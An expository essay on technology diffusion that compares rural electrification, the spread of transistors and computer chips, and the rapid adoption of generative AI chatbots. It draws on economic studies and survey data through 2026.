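In 1935 the US government set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for rural power lines. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) describe its methods in *Flip the Switch*. The loans ran for 25 years at about 3 percent interest, when similar borrowers would otherwise have paid about 6 percent. Few private utilities applied, because they thought the low electricity rates the REA required would make rural service unprofitable. About 90 percent of the money went to non-profit utility cooperatives owned by their customers.

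A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line serving about 800 customers, three quarters of them farms. That is 3.2 customers per mile, almost exactly the density that utilities had considered hopeless.

Cheaper construction, as well as cheap credit, contributed to the difference. REA engineers doubled the distance between poles and removed bulky hardware, and crews built the lines using assembly-line methods. The agency reported that these changes cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850. The typical loan works out at $920 a mile, which suggests the claim was about right.

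With three customers per mile, the cheaper line alone cuts the yearly repayment in the example from $52 to $22, while the cheaper loan alone cuts it to $38. Together they cut it to $16. Better engineering therefore did more than the interest subsidy to make farm lines affordable, although the REA was responsible for both.

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) also faced legal, social and commercial obstacles. Many states had no clear law for electric cooperatives, so the REA drafted a model bill, which 23 states had passed by 1940. Farmers had seen dairies and other cooperatives fail in the 1920s and were wary of joining another. Private companies sent people to local meetings to raise fears about what members would owe if a cooperative defaulted, although a member risked only a five-dollar fee. Organisers also needed permission to cross each landowner's property and a supplier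 who would sell them power cheaply. The REA turned down projects if the wholesale price was too high.

By 1940, five years into the programme, cooperatives and other borrowers had built more than 250,000 miles of line and connected over 956,000 farms. That was more farms than utilities had connected in the previous half century. About 744,000 farms received power from central stations in 1935, according to NRECA, the national association of rural electric cooperatives.

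At the end of 1942, only 0.7 percent of borrowers were behind on repaying principal, and more than half were ahead of schedule. Private utilities had evidently been too pessimistic about some rural lines. But the REA had chosen projects near the existing grid with access to cheap power, so its record is weaker evidence about whether more remote lines would have been profitable.

Many farms near a power line still had no electricity. The counts in USDA's *Census of Agriculture* for 1945 imply that a third of farms within a quarter of a mile of a distribution line had no electricity in the house in 1940, and 23 percent had none in 1945. These shares may be too high because some owners may not have answered the question. Wiring and appliances still cost money after the line arrived. The REA offered five-year loans for wiring, and other federal programmes from 1934 helped families borrow for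 appliances.

### What electricity did for rural areas

The REA chose places where service was cheaper to provide, so simply comparing counties with and without its loans would be misleading. Kitchens and Fishback instead examine whether, among 1,377 mostly rural counties, those that received more loan money per farm changed differently between about 1930 and 1940. They adjust for distance from the grid, other New Deal spending and conditions before the programme. As a check, they find that the loans do not predict how counties changed in the 1920s, before any loans had been made.

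The average loan, $77 per farm in the county, raised the total value of farm output by about 3 percent. Land and buildings lost about 16 percent of their value per acre over the decade, but would have lost about 20 percent without the loans. Infant mortality also fell faster in counties that received more money, and the loans account for about 13 percent of the decline there. The loans generally had small effects on manufacturing and retail, and no clear effect on population.

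Lewis and Severnini look at a longer period and use a different source of variation, the opening of large power plants. Utilities opened more than 600 of them between 1930 and 1960, and farms near a new plant usually got electricity sooner. Rural customers used less than a tenth of a typical plant's output, so companies are unlikely to have chosen sites to serve them. Lewis and Severnini compare rural counties in the same state by how much closer the nearest plant became.

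Lewis and Severnini find that electricity raised farmland and house prices and slowed the loss of farm jobs, but had no significant effect on local incomes. If electricity had only made farms more productive, wages should have risen, because workers would have needed more pay to cover higher housing costs. Wages should have fallen if it had only made homes more comfortable, because people would have accepted less pay to live there. The rise in property prices with little change in incomes suggests that electricity improved both farms and homes, and they attribute about 60 percent of the benefit to better homes.

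They estimate from the rise in land prices that a typical farm family would have given up 24 percent of its yearly income, about $2,400 in 1990 dollars, to have electricity. Three such families would together value a mile of line at $7,200 a year. Building that mile in the early 1930s cost $13,500 to $16,000, apparently also in 1990 dollars. On these numbers, the benefits of wiring even a thinly settled road would have exceeded the construction cost within a few years.

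A private utility could not collect all of that value, since it charged by the kilowatt-hour and many farmers were short of cash. The estimate also covers decades in which families could borrow to buy more and better appliances. Electricity was probably worth much less to a 1925 farm that could afford only a few lamps. The utilities may have been right that rural lines would lose them money, even if those lines would have benefited farmers greatly.

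Early access also had lasting effects. Counties that gained most of their access in the 1930s were 15 percent more populous by 2000 than similar counties that gained it in the next two decades. Employment was 18 percent higher, with much of the growth in construction, retail and other services. Some of the extra residents would otherwise have lived in the late-access counties, so the 15 percent difference overstates the effect on the national population.

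### Farms abroad

The delay on American farms was unusually long for an industrial country. In 1935, when about 11 percent of American farms had central-station power, the share was 90 percent in Germany and Japan and between 90 and 95 percent in France, according to NRECA. All four countries could use the same basic technology, and the United States was the richest.

Distance probably explains much of the gap. Many farmers in Europe and Japan lived in villages, where one mile of line could reach dozens of houses, while American farmhouses often stood alone on large holdings. The pattern within the United States fits this explanation. Massachusetts, which is small and densely settled, had connected nearly all its homes by the time the REA began and never formed a rural electric cooperative. Public policy may have mattered too, but we cannot separate its effect from that of geography using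 three national averages. The averages also cover only connections, not how much electricity the farms used.

### Electricity access today

More than 140 years after Pearl Street opened, electricity still does not reach everyone. The 2026 edition of *Tracking SDG 7* (IEA, IRENA, UNSD, World Bank and WHO) reports that 92 percent of the world's people had access in 2024. That left 655 million without it, down from 958 million in 2015. About 563 million of those without access in 2024 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Access was 98 percent in cities and 85 percent in rural areas, a much smaller gap than in the United States in 1930. National rates were as low as 5 percent in South Sudan and 13 percent in Chad.

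Progress has slowed. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* calculates that 89 million people gained access to electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million because population growth offset most of the new connections. It projects that 644 million people will still have no electricity in 2030.

Poverty now holds back access at least as much as distance. *Tracking SDG 7* estimates that only 22 percent of unconnected households can afford the monthly cost of basic service. Building lines to the rest will do little unless someone also subsidises their bills.

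Up to a decade after the grid reached 41 rural communities in Rwanda, nearly half of their households had no connection, according to *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection* by Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues. Even directly under the lines, only about 80 percent of households were connected. Connected households used little electricity and owned few appliances, and their use had not grown over time. American farms near a power line in the 1940s also connected gradually, but they had federal loans for wiring and appliances, and American homes in general were using more electricity each year.

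Even with a connection, many people in both cities and the countryside have electricity that is unreliable or too expensive to use much. Cooking is a good indication of how limited their use can be. About 2 billion people cooked mainly with wood, charcoal or other polluting fuels in 2024, three times the number without electricity. So at least 1.3 billion people had electricity but still cooked mainly with these fuels.

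## Why transistors and computer chips spread industry by industry

Manufacturers could buy transistors and solder them into products without waiting for poles and wires to be built, but someone had to design those products first, and each industry had to work out for itself what transistors were good for. Hearing aid makers switched almost completely to transistors within two years. Car makers and telephone companies adopted them later, although Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor with telephones in mind.

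### The transistor's first customers

AT&T connected telephone calls using electromechanical relays, which are switches with moving parts. By the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director at Bell Laboratories, thought relays would not cope with the growing number of calls and wanted an electronic replacement. Langlois's *Computers and Semiconductors* describes how, once AT&T had the transistor, it sold cheap licences, held technical meetings and let other firms' engineers visit. The company was under antitrust pressure, but it also expected other firms' improvements to the transistor to help its telephone business. Patents therefore did little to slow the transistor's spread.

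Price was a bigger obstacle. Transistors at first cost much more than vacuum tubes, which engineers knew and trusted. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* estimates that the transistor took close to a decade after its invention to have its first real impact on everyday life. Tubes were bulky and used a lot of power, because each had a filament that had to stay hot. These drawbacks hardly mattered in a radio that plugged into the wall, but they were serious in a battery-powered device that a person wore all day.

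The first American consumer product with a transistor was a hearing aid that Sonotone sold for $229.50 in 1952, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. It had one transistor and two tubes. An all-transistor model followed in 1953, and 97 percent of hearing aids used only transistors by 1954. Pocket radios came next. The Regency TR-1 went on sale in October 1954 for $49.95 and sold more than 100,000 units. Within six months, Sony was selling a radio in the United States for $29.95.

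Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, use the transistor to study why some industries adopt a new technology before others. Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, reports their finding that hearing aids, radios and computers were early adopters, followed by cars and then telecommunications. In their theory, an industry cannot profit from a general-purpose technology until someone has developed components to go with it, and components made for the old technology do not fit. An industry that switches therefore first spends money and labour on development, with little gain in output, and its output rises later. Because industries switch at different times, the economy passes through a series of these cycles.

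The early adopters seem to have been industries that could gain a lot from transistors without much development work. A hearing aid was already an electronic amplifier, so its maker mainly had to redesign a small circuit. Computer makers had even more to gain, because machines built with tubes were huge and used a lot of power. The ENIAC, finished in 1945, contained 18,000 tubes, filled 1,800 square feet and drew 174 kilowatts. Cars, by contrast, were mostly mechanical, so engineers had to find functions that electronics could perform better. AT&T began using transistors early in some of its equipment, but, like the factory owners who kept their steam engines, it also had a huge amount of older equipment, in this case relays, that still worked.

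An industry could adopt transistors widely and still use few of them. Hearing aids were a small market, yet supplying them made Raytheon the largest transistor manufacturer from 1952 to 1955.

The American military was a much larger early customer. It cared more about reliability than price, so it bought components that were still too expensive for most businesses. Langlois reports that almost all historians think these purchases helped the industry more than the government's research funding did. Research contracts tended to go to established makers of vacuum tubes, but the military bought far more from newer firms that specialised in semiconductors. Commercial demand then grew faster than military demand, and by the mid-1970s the government bought less than a tenth of the industry's output.

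### Low yields and the learning curve

Semiconductors were expensive at first largely because factories had to throw most of them away. A speck of dust or a slight error in processing can ruin a chip. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output may be faulty, but that the share can fall below 10 percent with experience.

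Chips are made in batches on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Suppose that processing a wafer costs $1,000 and that it holds 500 chips. If 10 percent of them work, each good chip costs $20. If 90 percent work, each costs $2.22, one-ninth as much, even though the wafer costs the same to process.

Economists summarise such gains with a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number produced so far doubles. If the first Q₁ chips bring the cost to C₁ and the learning rate is r, then:

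C = C₁ × (1 - r)^n, where n = log₂(Q/Q₁)

Q is total output to date, so n is the number of times output has doubled since Q₁. Irwin and Klenow estimated r from quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992, and found an average of 20 percent. An older rule of thumb put it at 28 percent. The table applies both rates to an imaginary chip that costs $20 after the first million chips are made.

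| Total made so far | Cost if r is 20% | Cost if r is 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 million | $16.00 | $14.40 |
| 4 million | $12.80 | $10.37 |
| 32 million | $6.55 | $3.87 |
| 1,024 million | $2.15 | $0.75 |

At the lower rate, going from one million chips to two million cuts the cost per chip by $4. The tenth doubling requires another 512 million chips and saves only 54 cents per chip. A manufacturer can therefore achieve its largest cost reductions with fairly modest sales, but somebody must first buy chips at $20. The military and hearing aid users were willing to pay the high early prices for transistors.

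The 28 percent figure is weaker evidence than its wide use suggests. It comes from comparing average prices with total output in 1964–75, without accounting for anything else that changed. Irwin and Klenow's data are much better, but a link between output and cost does not mean that volume alone lowers costs. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields, and finds that firms lose some of the knowledge when they move a process away from where they developed it.

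Experience making one generation of chips also helped firms less with the next than many people in the industry believed. Irwin and Klenow found only weak carry-over, in two of the seven generations. Firms learned from each other as much across borders as within them, but they learned about three times as much from making an extra chip themselves as from an extra chip made by another firm. Later estimates by Goldberg, Juhász and their co-authors also show firms learning product by product and from companies abroad.

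Learning of this kind cannot explain most of the fall in chip prices. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that the price of a kilobit of memory fell by a factor of 5,000 in about 15 years. At a 20 percent learning rate, that would take 38 doublings of total output, or a 300-billion-fold increase. Most of the fall must have come from fitting more memory on each chip.

### Integrated circuits and microprocessors

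Cheap, reliable transistors were not enough for complex machines, because workers still had to connect them. If a machine has 1,000 connections and each has a 99.99 percent chance of working, the machine has about a 90 percent chance of working. With 10,000 connections, the chance falls to about 37 percent.

The integrated circuit solved this by putting many transistors and their connections on one chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented it independently in 1958 and 1959. Noyce used the planar process, Fairchild's method of building transistors in flat layers on a silicon surface. Langlois considers this process more important than the integrated circuit itself because manufacturers could keep refining it to make transistors smaller. The number of transistors on a chip rose from about 10 to 4,000 in the first decade, to over 500,000 in the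 second and to 100 million in the third, while the cost of processing a wafer rose only modestly.

As chips became cheaper, they began to replace mechanical parts. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that doing a mechanical job with binary logic often takes far more steps. A clockmaker can slow a motion down with a few gears, but a digital circuit does it with a chain of identical switches, each of which halves the rate. The crystal in a typical quartz watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, so the circuit has to halve the rate 15 times to get one tick per second. This is clumsy, but manufacturers can make identical switches in enormous numbers, while gears come in too many sizes for that. The electronic version becomes the better choice once switches are cheap enough, which happens at a different time for each product.

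An integrated circuit designed for one product was still often of little use in another. A microprocessor could be used in many products because customers could adapt it by writing software. Intel developed its first one for a Japanese calculator company, Busicom, and put it on general sale in 1971. Microprocessors made it cheaper to try chips in a new product, but somebody still had to write the software. By one estimate that Langlois cites, software made up 8 percent of the value of early computer systems and about 40 percent later, when programming had become a serious bottleneck for IBM.

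### Waiting for each other

Software is one form of co-invention. According to *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, economists explain when firms adopt general-purpose technologies mainly by how much co-invention costs each firm. Banks were among the earliest users of mainframe computers. They still had to write programs for handling transactions and change their procedures, but keeping accounts was already a form of calculation, so they could see what a computer would do for them more easily than car makers could.

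Co-invention also gives chip makers and users a reason to wait for each other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show this with a mathematical model in which each side takes the other's decisions as given. The invented figures below illustrate their argument. A chip maker can spend $60 million to develop a better chip, and a car maker can spend another $60 million to develop an engine controller that uses it. The finished controller would bring in $200 million, which the two would split evenly. Neither project would earn anything without the other.

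If both invest, each gains $40 million, but if only one invests, it loses $60 million. Each may therefore reasonably wait for the other to move first.

The chip maker may refuse to invest even if it is certain that the car maker will. Suppose competition from other chip makers means that it would collect only $50 million of the $200 million. It will then refuse to spend $60 million, and the two companies will miss out on a combined gain of $80 million. The car maker faces the same problem if the chip maker has the stronger bargaining position.

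The loss grows when more industries use the same chips. A new engine controller increases demand for better chips, which also help companies that make cameras or medical scanners. The car maker has no reason to count these benefits when it decides whether to invest. In a version of the model with many rounds of invention, each side also invests less when it cannot foresee the other's progress.

For companies that made both chips and finished products, being able to plan the two together evidently mattered less than commitment to the new technology. The big American electronics firms had led in vacuum tubes, but after the integrated circuit arrived they lost ground to specialists such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild. Langlois cites the explanation that semiconductors were a small part of the large firms' sales and got little attention from senior managers.

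Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue only that invention will be slower than it could have been, so the rapid progress of a specialised chip industry is consistent with their argument. Nobody can observe how fast chips would have improved with better coordination. Several features of the industry also made poor coordination less of a problem. Military orders gave chip makers a market before most commercial users were ready, and cheap licences let many firms work on improvements. Users could also plan around the rough forecast provided by Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that each new chip held about twice as many transistors as the one released 18 to 24 months before.

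### Information technology compared with electricity

Jovanovic and Rousseau provide the most direct comparison between chips and electric power. They look at information technology (IT), meaning computers, related equipment and software, and date both technologies by the same rule. An era begins when the technology reaches 1 percent diffusion in the median industry and ends when the adoption curve flattens.

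For electricity, Jovanovic and Rousseau rank 15 manufacturing industries by the share of their horsepower that came from electric motors. The middle industry reached 1 percent in about 1894. For IT, they rank 62 industries by the share of computers and software in their capital stock, and the middle one reached 1 percent in 1971. These dates happen to coincide with the opening of the Niagara Falls plant and the release of Intel's first microprocessor. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that 1 percent may not be the right threshold. If anything, it favors IT, because it leaves out the 24 years between the transistor's appearance and 1971, but only the 12 years between the opening of the Pearl Street station and 1894.

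Electrification leveled off around 1929, after 35 years, while IT was still spreading after more than 30. Jovanovic and Rousseau also find that electricity adoption stopped accelerating by about 1905, 11 years into its era, while IT adoption kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years in.

IT also spread less evenly than electricity. By 1975 computers and software made up over 5 percent of capital in the six leading industries, but some industries used little of either for another decade. The leaders tended to stay ahead in both eras. The correlation between industries' rankings at the start and 40 years later was 0.64 for electricity (1889–1929) and 0.56 for IT (1961–2001), where 1 would mean the order had not changed.

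Households took up personal computers about as fast as they had connected to electricity, counting from 1971 for computers and 1894 for electricity. But there were no affordable personal computers until the 1980s, and if the count started then, computers would appear to have spread faster than electricity. Electricity's spread would also look faster if counted from 1915, when useful appliances began to appear.

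### Why cheaper computers did not spread faster

The slow spread of IT among firms is puzzling because computers became cheaper much faster than electricity did. The price of electricity fell 10-fold over the twentieth century, or about 2 percent a year, while the price of computers fell 10,000-fold over four decades, or about 21 percent a year. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The computer series accounts for improvements in computers, but the electricity series is the price of a kilowatt-hour, so it leaves out improvements in motors. The computer series also joins an index for all kinds of computer to a later one for personal computers only. Even so, no plausible correction would close the gap.

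Falling prices can make it worthwhile to delay a purchase. Suppose a machine costs $10,000, never wears out and saves its owner $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 6 percent. If the price is steady, the firm should buy at once, since the savings are more than three times the $600 a year in interest. But if the price is falling by 20 percent a year, a firm that waits a year pays $8,000 instead of $10,000 and avoids $600 in interest. It gains $2,600 by waiting and gives up only $2,000 in savings. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that, besides the gain from waiting, electrical equipment may have been more profitable than computers.

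The firm in this example waits two years. By then the price is $6,400, and another year's delay would gain it only $1,664.

But waiting is probably only part of the explanation. On these assumptions, a firm buys once the price drops below about 4 times its yearly saving, while a firm that ignored future price cuts would buy once it dropped below about 17 times. The price takes six or seven years to fall from the higher threshold to the lower, however much the firm saves. Waiting therefore delays the S-curve by several years at most and does not make it much less steep.

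Complementary investment may explain more, because software, training and reorganisation did not become 10,000 times cheaper. If hardware is only a tenth of the full cost of a computer system, as in the estimate Hall cited, free hardware would cut the total by only 10 percent.

If reorganisation was the obstacle, new firms should have had an advantage, because they had no old habits or equipment to replace. Jovanovic and Rousseau find some evidence for this in stock market data. Newly listed companies invested especially heavily in the early years of electrification. In the IT era, their investment mostly lagged behind that of the economy as a whole and caught up only later. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that IT was costly to adjust to even for new firms, until equipment and software became cheap enough. Industries with more new listings also tended to use more of the new technology in both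 eras, but the relationship was not statistically significant in either.

For households, the main barrier to personal computers was probably the effort of learning to use them.

### Horsepower and capital are different units

The finding that IT spread more slowly through firms also depends on how Jovanovic and Rousseau measure the two technologies. They measure electrification by electric motors' share of horsepower, and IT by its share of capital. Electric motors could do nearly all the work of driving machinery, so a factory could get 90 percent of its power from them. No factory could have 90 percent of its capital in computers, because capital also includes buildings, vehicles and furnaces. The height of the two curves is therefore weak evidence of which technology spread further, and Jovanovic and Rousseau rely mainly on the curves' shapes and timing.

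Jovanovic and Rousseau value capital at 1996 prices, when computing power had become very cheap. This understates how much firms had committed to computers in the 1970s and makes the later rise in the IT curve look steeper. Suppose a computer and a building cost the same in 1971, and the price of computing power then fell by 20 percent a year relative to buildings. At 1996 prices, the old computer would count for only about 0.4 percent as much as the building. Software reduces the distortion because its measured price fell much less. If firms' capital were valued at the prices of the time, IT would probably have reached 1 percent in the median industry before 1971.

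The household figures are easier to compare because both measure the share of homes that had adopted the technology at all. They show little difference in how quickly homes adopted the two technologies.

### Computers and the productivity figures

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had been buying computers for decades, yet American output per hour had grown much more slowly since 1973 than before, a puzzle that became known as Solow's productivity paradox. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that productivity growth was also lower early in the electrical era than in the decades just before it.

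Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. The table divides the growth of output per hour into its sources, in percentage points a year, using figures from Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*.

| | 1948–73 | 1973–90 | 1990–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 2.82 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 2.11 |
| From using more IT equipment and software | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
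| From greater efficiency in producing IT | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| From everything else | 2.61 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

These figures suggest that computers were contributing to productivity all along. Their contribution more than doubled after 1973, but the contribution of everything else fell by almost two percentage points, which hid the increase. Computers were also a small part of the economy, and even in 1999 the services of computer hardware made up only 1.6 percent of national income. An input that small can grow by 36 percent a year, as computers did in the late 1990s, and add only about 0.6 percentage points to annual economic growth.

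Between the early and late 1990s, growth in output per hour rose by 0.92 percentage points, and the two IT rows account for 0.71 points of that increase. The timing also fits, because in about 1995 chip makers began releasing new generations every two years instead of every three, and computer prices began falling by 32 percent a year instead of 16.

This resolves the paradox only in part. Productivity was still growing more slowly than before 1973, and more than a third of IT's contribution came from making computers, not from using them. The figure in the row for using IT also rests partly on an untested assumption. Growth accounting multiplies the growth of each input by its share of income, which is valid if firms earn an ordinary return on their computers.

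If computers had allowed firms to reorganise and become more efficient, as electric motors did in the 1920s, total factor productivity should have risen outside the IT industry. Its growth there was close to zero in 1990–95 and 0.25 percent a year in 1995–99. Four years at the height of an investment boom are too few to show that this improvement would last.

### Why each chip saturates but chips do not

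A generation of memory chips may dominate the market for only a few years before a larger one replaces it. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, developed a model for products of this kind. Each generation spreads along an S-curve, and also takes customers from the one before. Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, write it for two generations as:

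S₁(t) = F₁(t) × m₁ × [1 - F₂(t - τ)]

S₂(t) = F₂(t - τ) × [m₂ + F₁(t) × m₁]

S₁ and S₂ are the units in use at time t, and the second generation goes on sale at time τ. The first generation has a potential market of m₁. The second adds new uses worth m₂, because it is cheaper or better. F₁ and F₂ are S-curves that rise from 0 to 1. They come from an earlier model by Frank Bass, in which some people adopt a product independently and others copy existing users:

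F(t) = (1 - e^-(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) × e^-(p+q)t)

Here p is the strength of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. In the first equation, the term in square brackets is the share of first-generation customers who have not yet switched to the second generation. In the second equation, those who have switched join the customers for the new uses.

The table shows an invented example with three generations, released four years apart, whose new markets are 100, 200 and 400 million units. In the example, p is 0.02 and q is 0.8 a year, and the same rule applies when the third generation replaces the second.

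| Year | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 million | 0 | 0 | 38 million |
| 8 | 58 million | 113 million | 0 | 171 million |
| 12 | 5 million | 174 million | 262 million | 442 million |
| 16 | Under 1 million | 16 million | 661 million | 678 million |

The first generation peaks at about 70 million units between years 6 and 7, well short of its potential market of 100 million. Total use then rises several-fold, so looking at that product alone would give the false impression that demand had reached its limit. Adding the equations together cancels out the customers who switch, which leaves total use as F₁m₁ + F₂m₂ + F₃m₃. This total stops growing only when new generations stop bringing new uses. In this example it would level off at 700 million, unless a fourth generation appeared.

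Kaldasch (2015), in *Dynamic Model of Markets of Successive Product Generations*, compares a similar model with the history of memory chips and finds that, as expected, sales of each generation rise rapidly to a peak and then decline slowly. Norton and Bass tested their model by fitting it to the early part of their data and forecasting later shipments.

*A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* notes that the model does not separate customers who replace an old chip from those who skip the old generation and start with the new one. The model also assumes that nobody goes back to an earlier generation. Predicting when chips as a whole will saturate is a more serious problem, because it depends on the new market that each future generation will open. Those markets depend on co-invention by users, and in 1960 nobody could have included engine controllers or personal computers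 in the estimate.

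## How many people use AI, and why use grew so quickly

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free website. In most countries, anyone with an internet connection and a phone or computer could open an account and start using it the same day. The steam engines and shafting already in factories had delayed the adoption of electric motors, but chatbots benefited from existing equipment because people could use them on devices they had bought for other reasons.

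### Delays that chatbots avoided

An American home needed a power line, wiring and a lamp or appliance before it could use electricity. A chatbot user needs a device and a network, plus a payment card for the paid versions, and most people in rich countries had all of these by 2022. AI companies still had to build data centres, but a data centre can serve users thousands of miles away, so they didn't have to run a new line down each street.

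Chatbots also cost nothing to try. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million American consumers to estimate that about 2.9 percent of consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Around that time, 62 percent of working-age adults used generative AI. The two figures cover different populations, and some people use versions their employers pay for, but the figures suggest that only about one user in twenty pays personally. The paper also finds that consumers are very sensitive to price, so many fewer people would probably use chatbots without free versions.

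In the probit model, high initial prices slow early adoption. If a technology is free from the first day, everyone who expects even a small benefit can start using it at once.

A free product also gives people little reason to wait. Firms could save money by delaying a computer purchase while prices fell, but waiting a year to start using a free chatbot saves nothing. Users also get most improvements without buying anything, because the company runs the model on its own computers and can replace it there. The owner of a 1985 personal computer usually had to buy a new machine to get a big improvement.

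Learning to use a computer was probably the main barrier for households in the 1980s. Chatbots accept ordinary sentences, so a beginner can get a useful answer within minutes, although learning to use them well takes longer.

Employees could also start using AI without waiting for their employers, because they can open a chatbot in a web browser. A machinist could not electrify a lathe alone. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) quotes the head of Box, a cloud storage company, who remembers employees signing up for Box in the early 2010s without involving their IT departments.

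Bick and colleagues suggest that AI may have spread faster than computers did because it is cheap and easy to use. If so, the gap should be largest where people had to buy their own computers, and their first results roughly fit that. In 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer, 25 percent of American workers used a computer for their jobs. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs. Employers had paid for the office computers, so workers' own costs were low in both cases. Outside work, where families had to buy the computer, AI spread much faster than computers had.

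This is only one comparison, and chatbots may have been more useful at home than early computers were. Low cost also better explains why people try AI than how much they use it. Fitting AI into a company's work can still require the kind of reorganisation that slowed the spread of electricity and computers.

### How Bick, Blandin and Deming measure AI use

The US figures easiest to compare with those for earlier technologies come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. It is modeled on the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey that produces the unemployment rate. In October 1984 the government began asking workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Forty years later Bick and colleagues asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a similar question about use outside work. Anyone who answers yes to either question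 counts as a user. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the team also kept the government's order of questions so it could compare the technologies directly.

The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of Americans. Qualtrics, which runs the survey, invites people so that the sample roughly matches the population by age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. It drops those who answer suspiciously fast or will not promise to give their best answers. About 5,000 people took part in August 2024 and slightly more in November.

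Bick and colleagues then use weights to correct the remaining mismatches. People aged 18 to 24 made up 15.0 percent of the working-age population in 2024 but only 11.7 percent of the sample. If age were the only mismatch, each young respondent would count as 15.0/11.7, or about 1.28 people. The actual weights adjust for education, employment, occupation and many other characteristics at the same time.

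Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured characteristics. People who join an online panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which would make AI use look more common than it is. Bick and colleagues asked a different online panel the same questions in December 2024 and got very similar results. A quirk of one panel is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but both panels could share the same bias. The researchers also report that their results are consistent with other surveys of ChatGPT use, including some that people could answer without internet access.

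### Why the early figures went up

Bick, Blandin and Deming first reported that 39.4 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024. They have since revised that figure to 44.6 percent because of an experiment on the order of the survey questions, which they describe in the journal appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

The early surveys asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said yes whether they used it. In August 2025 the researchers randomly gave half of the respondents a version that asked about use first. People who said they did not use it could then say this was because they had never heard of it. Of the respondents given the original version, 79.6 percent had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4 percent of those given the new one. Among people who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups.

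The original order therefore missed some users. Some people may have said they had never heard of AI to avoid further questions. Multiplying the first estimate by 88.4/79.6 roughly corrects for the missed users, raising it from 39.4 percent to 43.8 percent. The researchers' method adjusts separately for different groups and gives a slightly higher figure.

This correction assumes that question order had the same effect in 2024 as in 2025. Some evidence supports this, because in August 2024, 79.4 percent of respondents said they had heard of generative AI, almost the same share as a year later. The new order is closer to the 1984 survey, which asked workers directly whether they used a computer.

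### Results from 2024 to 2026

The table combines Bick and colleagues' overall figures with their separate series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. The last row comes from Harvard University's tracker.

| Quarter | Working-age adults, any use | Employed adults, for work | Working-age adults, outside work |
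|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | No figure |
| First quarter of 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | No figure |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 60.8% | About 44% | No figure |

Use at work barely changed until early 2025, then rose by more than 12 percentage points in 15 months. Personal use is still more common. In the second quarter of 2026, only 7 percent of working-age adults used AI only at work, so almost nine in ten users used it at least partly outside work.

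The small fall in the latest quarter could easily be chance. With 5,000 randomly chosen respondents in each quarter, sampling error alone would often produce a difference of up to 1.9 points between two quarters. Weighting the responses makes this margin somewhat wider.

The tracker also states that 40.5 percent of employed people used AI for work in August 2026. This is more likely the share who used it in the previous week than a sharp drop from 45.2 percent. The tracker gives about 44 percent when it compares AI with computers, and Poleg, who follows the same data, puts weekly use at work at nearly four in ten for the second quarter.

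### AI compared with computers and the internet

To compare AI with earlier technologies, Bick and colleagues count the years from each one's first mass-market product. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (St. Louis Fed, 2024) summarizes their first results and gives the starting dates. The count starts in August 1981 for personal computers, with the IBM PC. For the internet, it starts in April 1995, when the US government retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. For generative AI, it starts in November 2022, with ChatGPT.

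Counting from these dates, about 20 percent of people used a personal computer after three years, and about 20 percent used the internet after two. The first estimate for AI was nearly 40 percent after less than two years. Internet use took about five years to reach that level, and personal computer use took about twelve.

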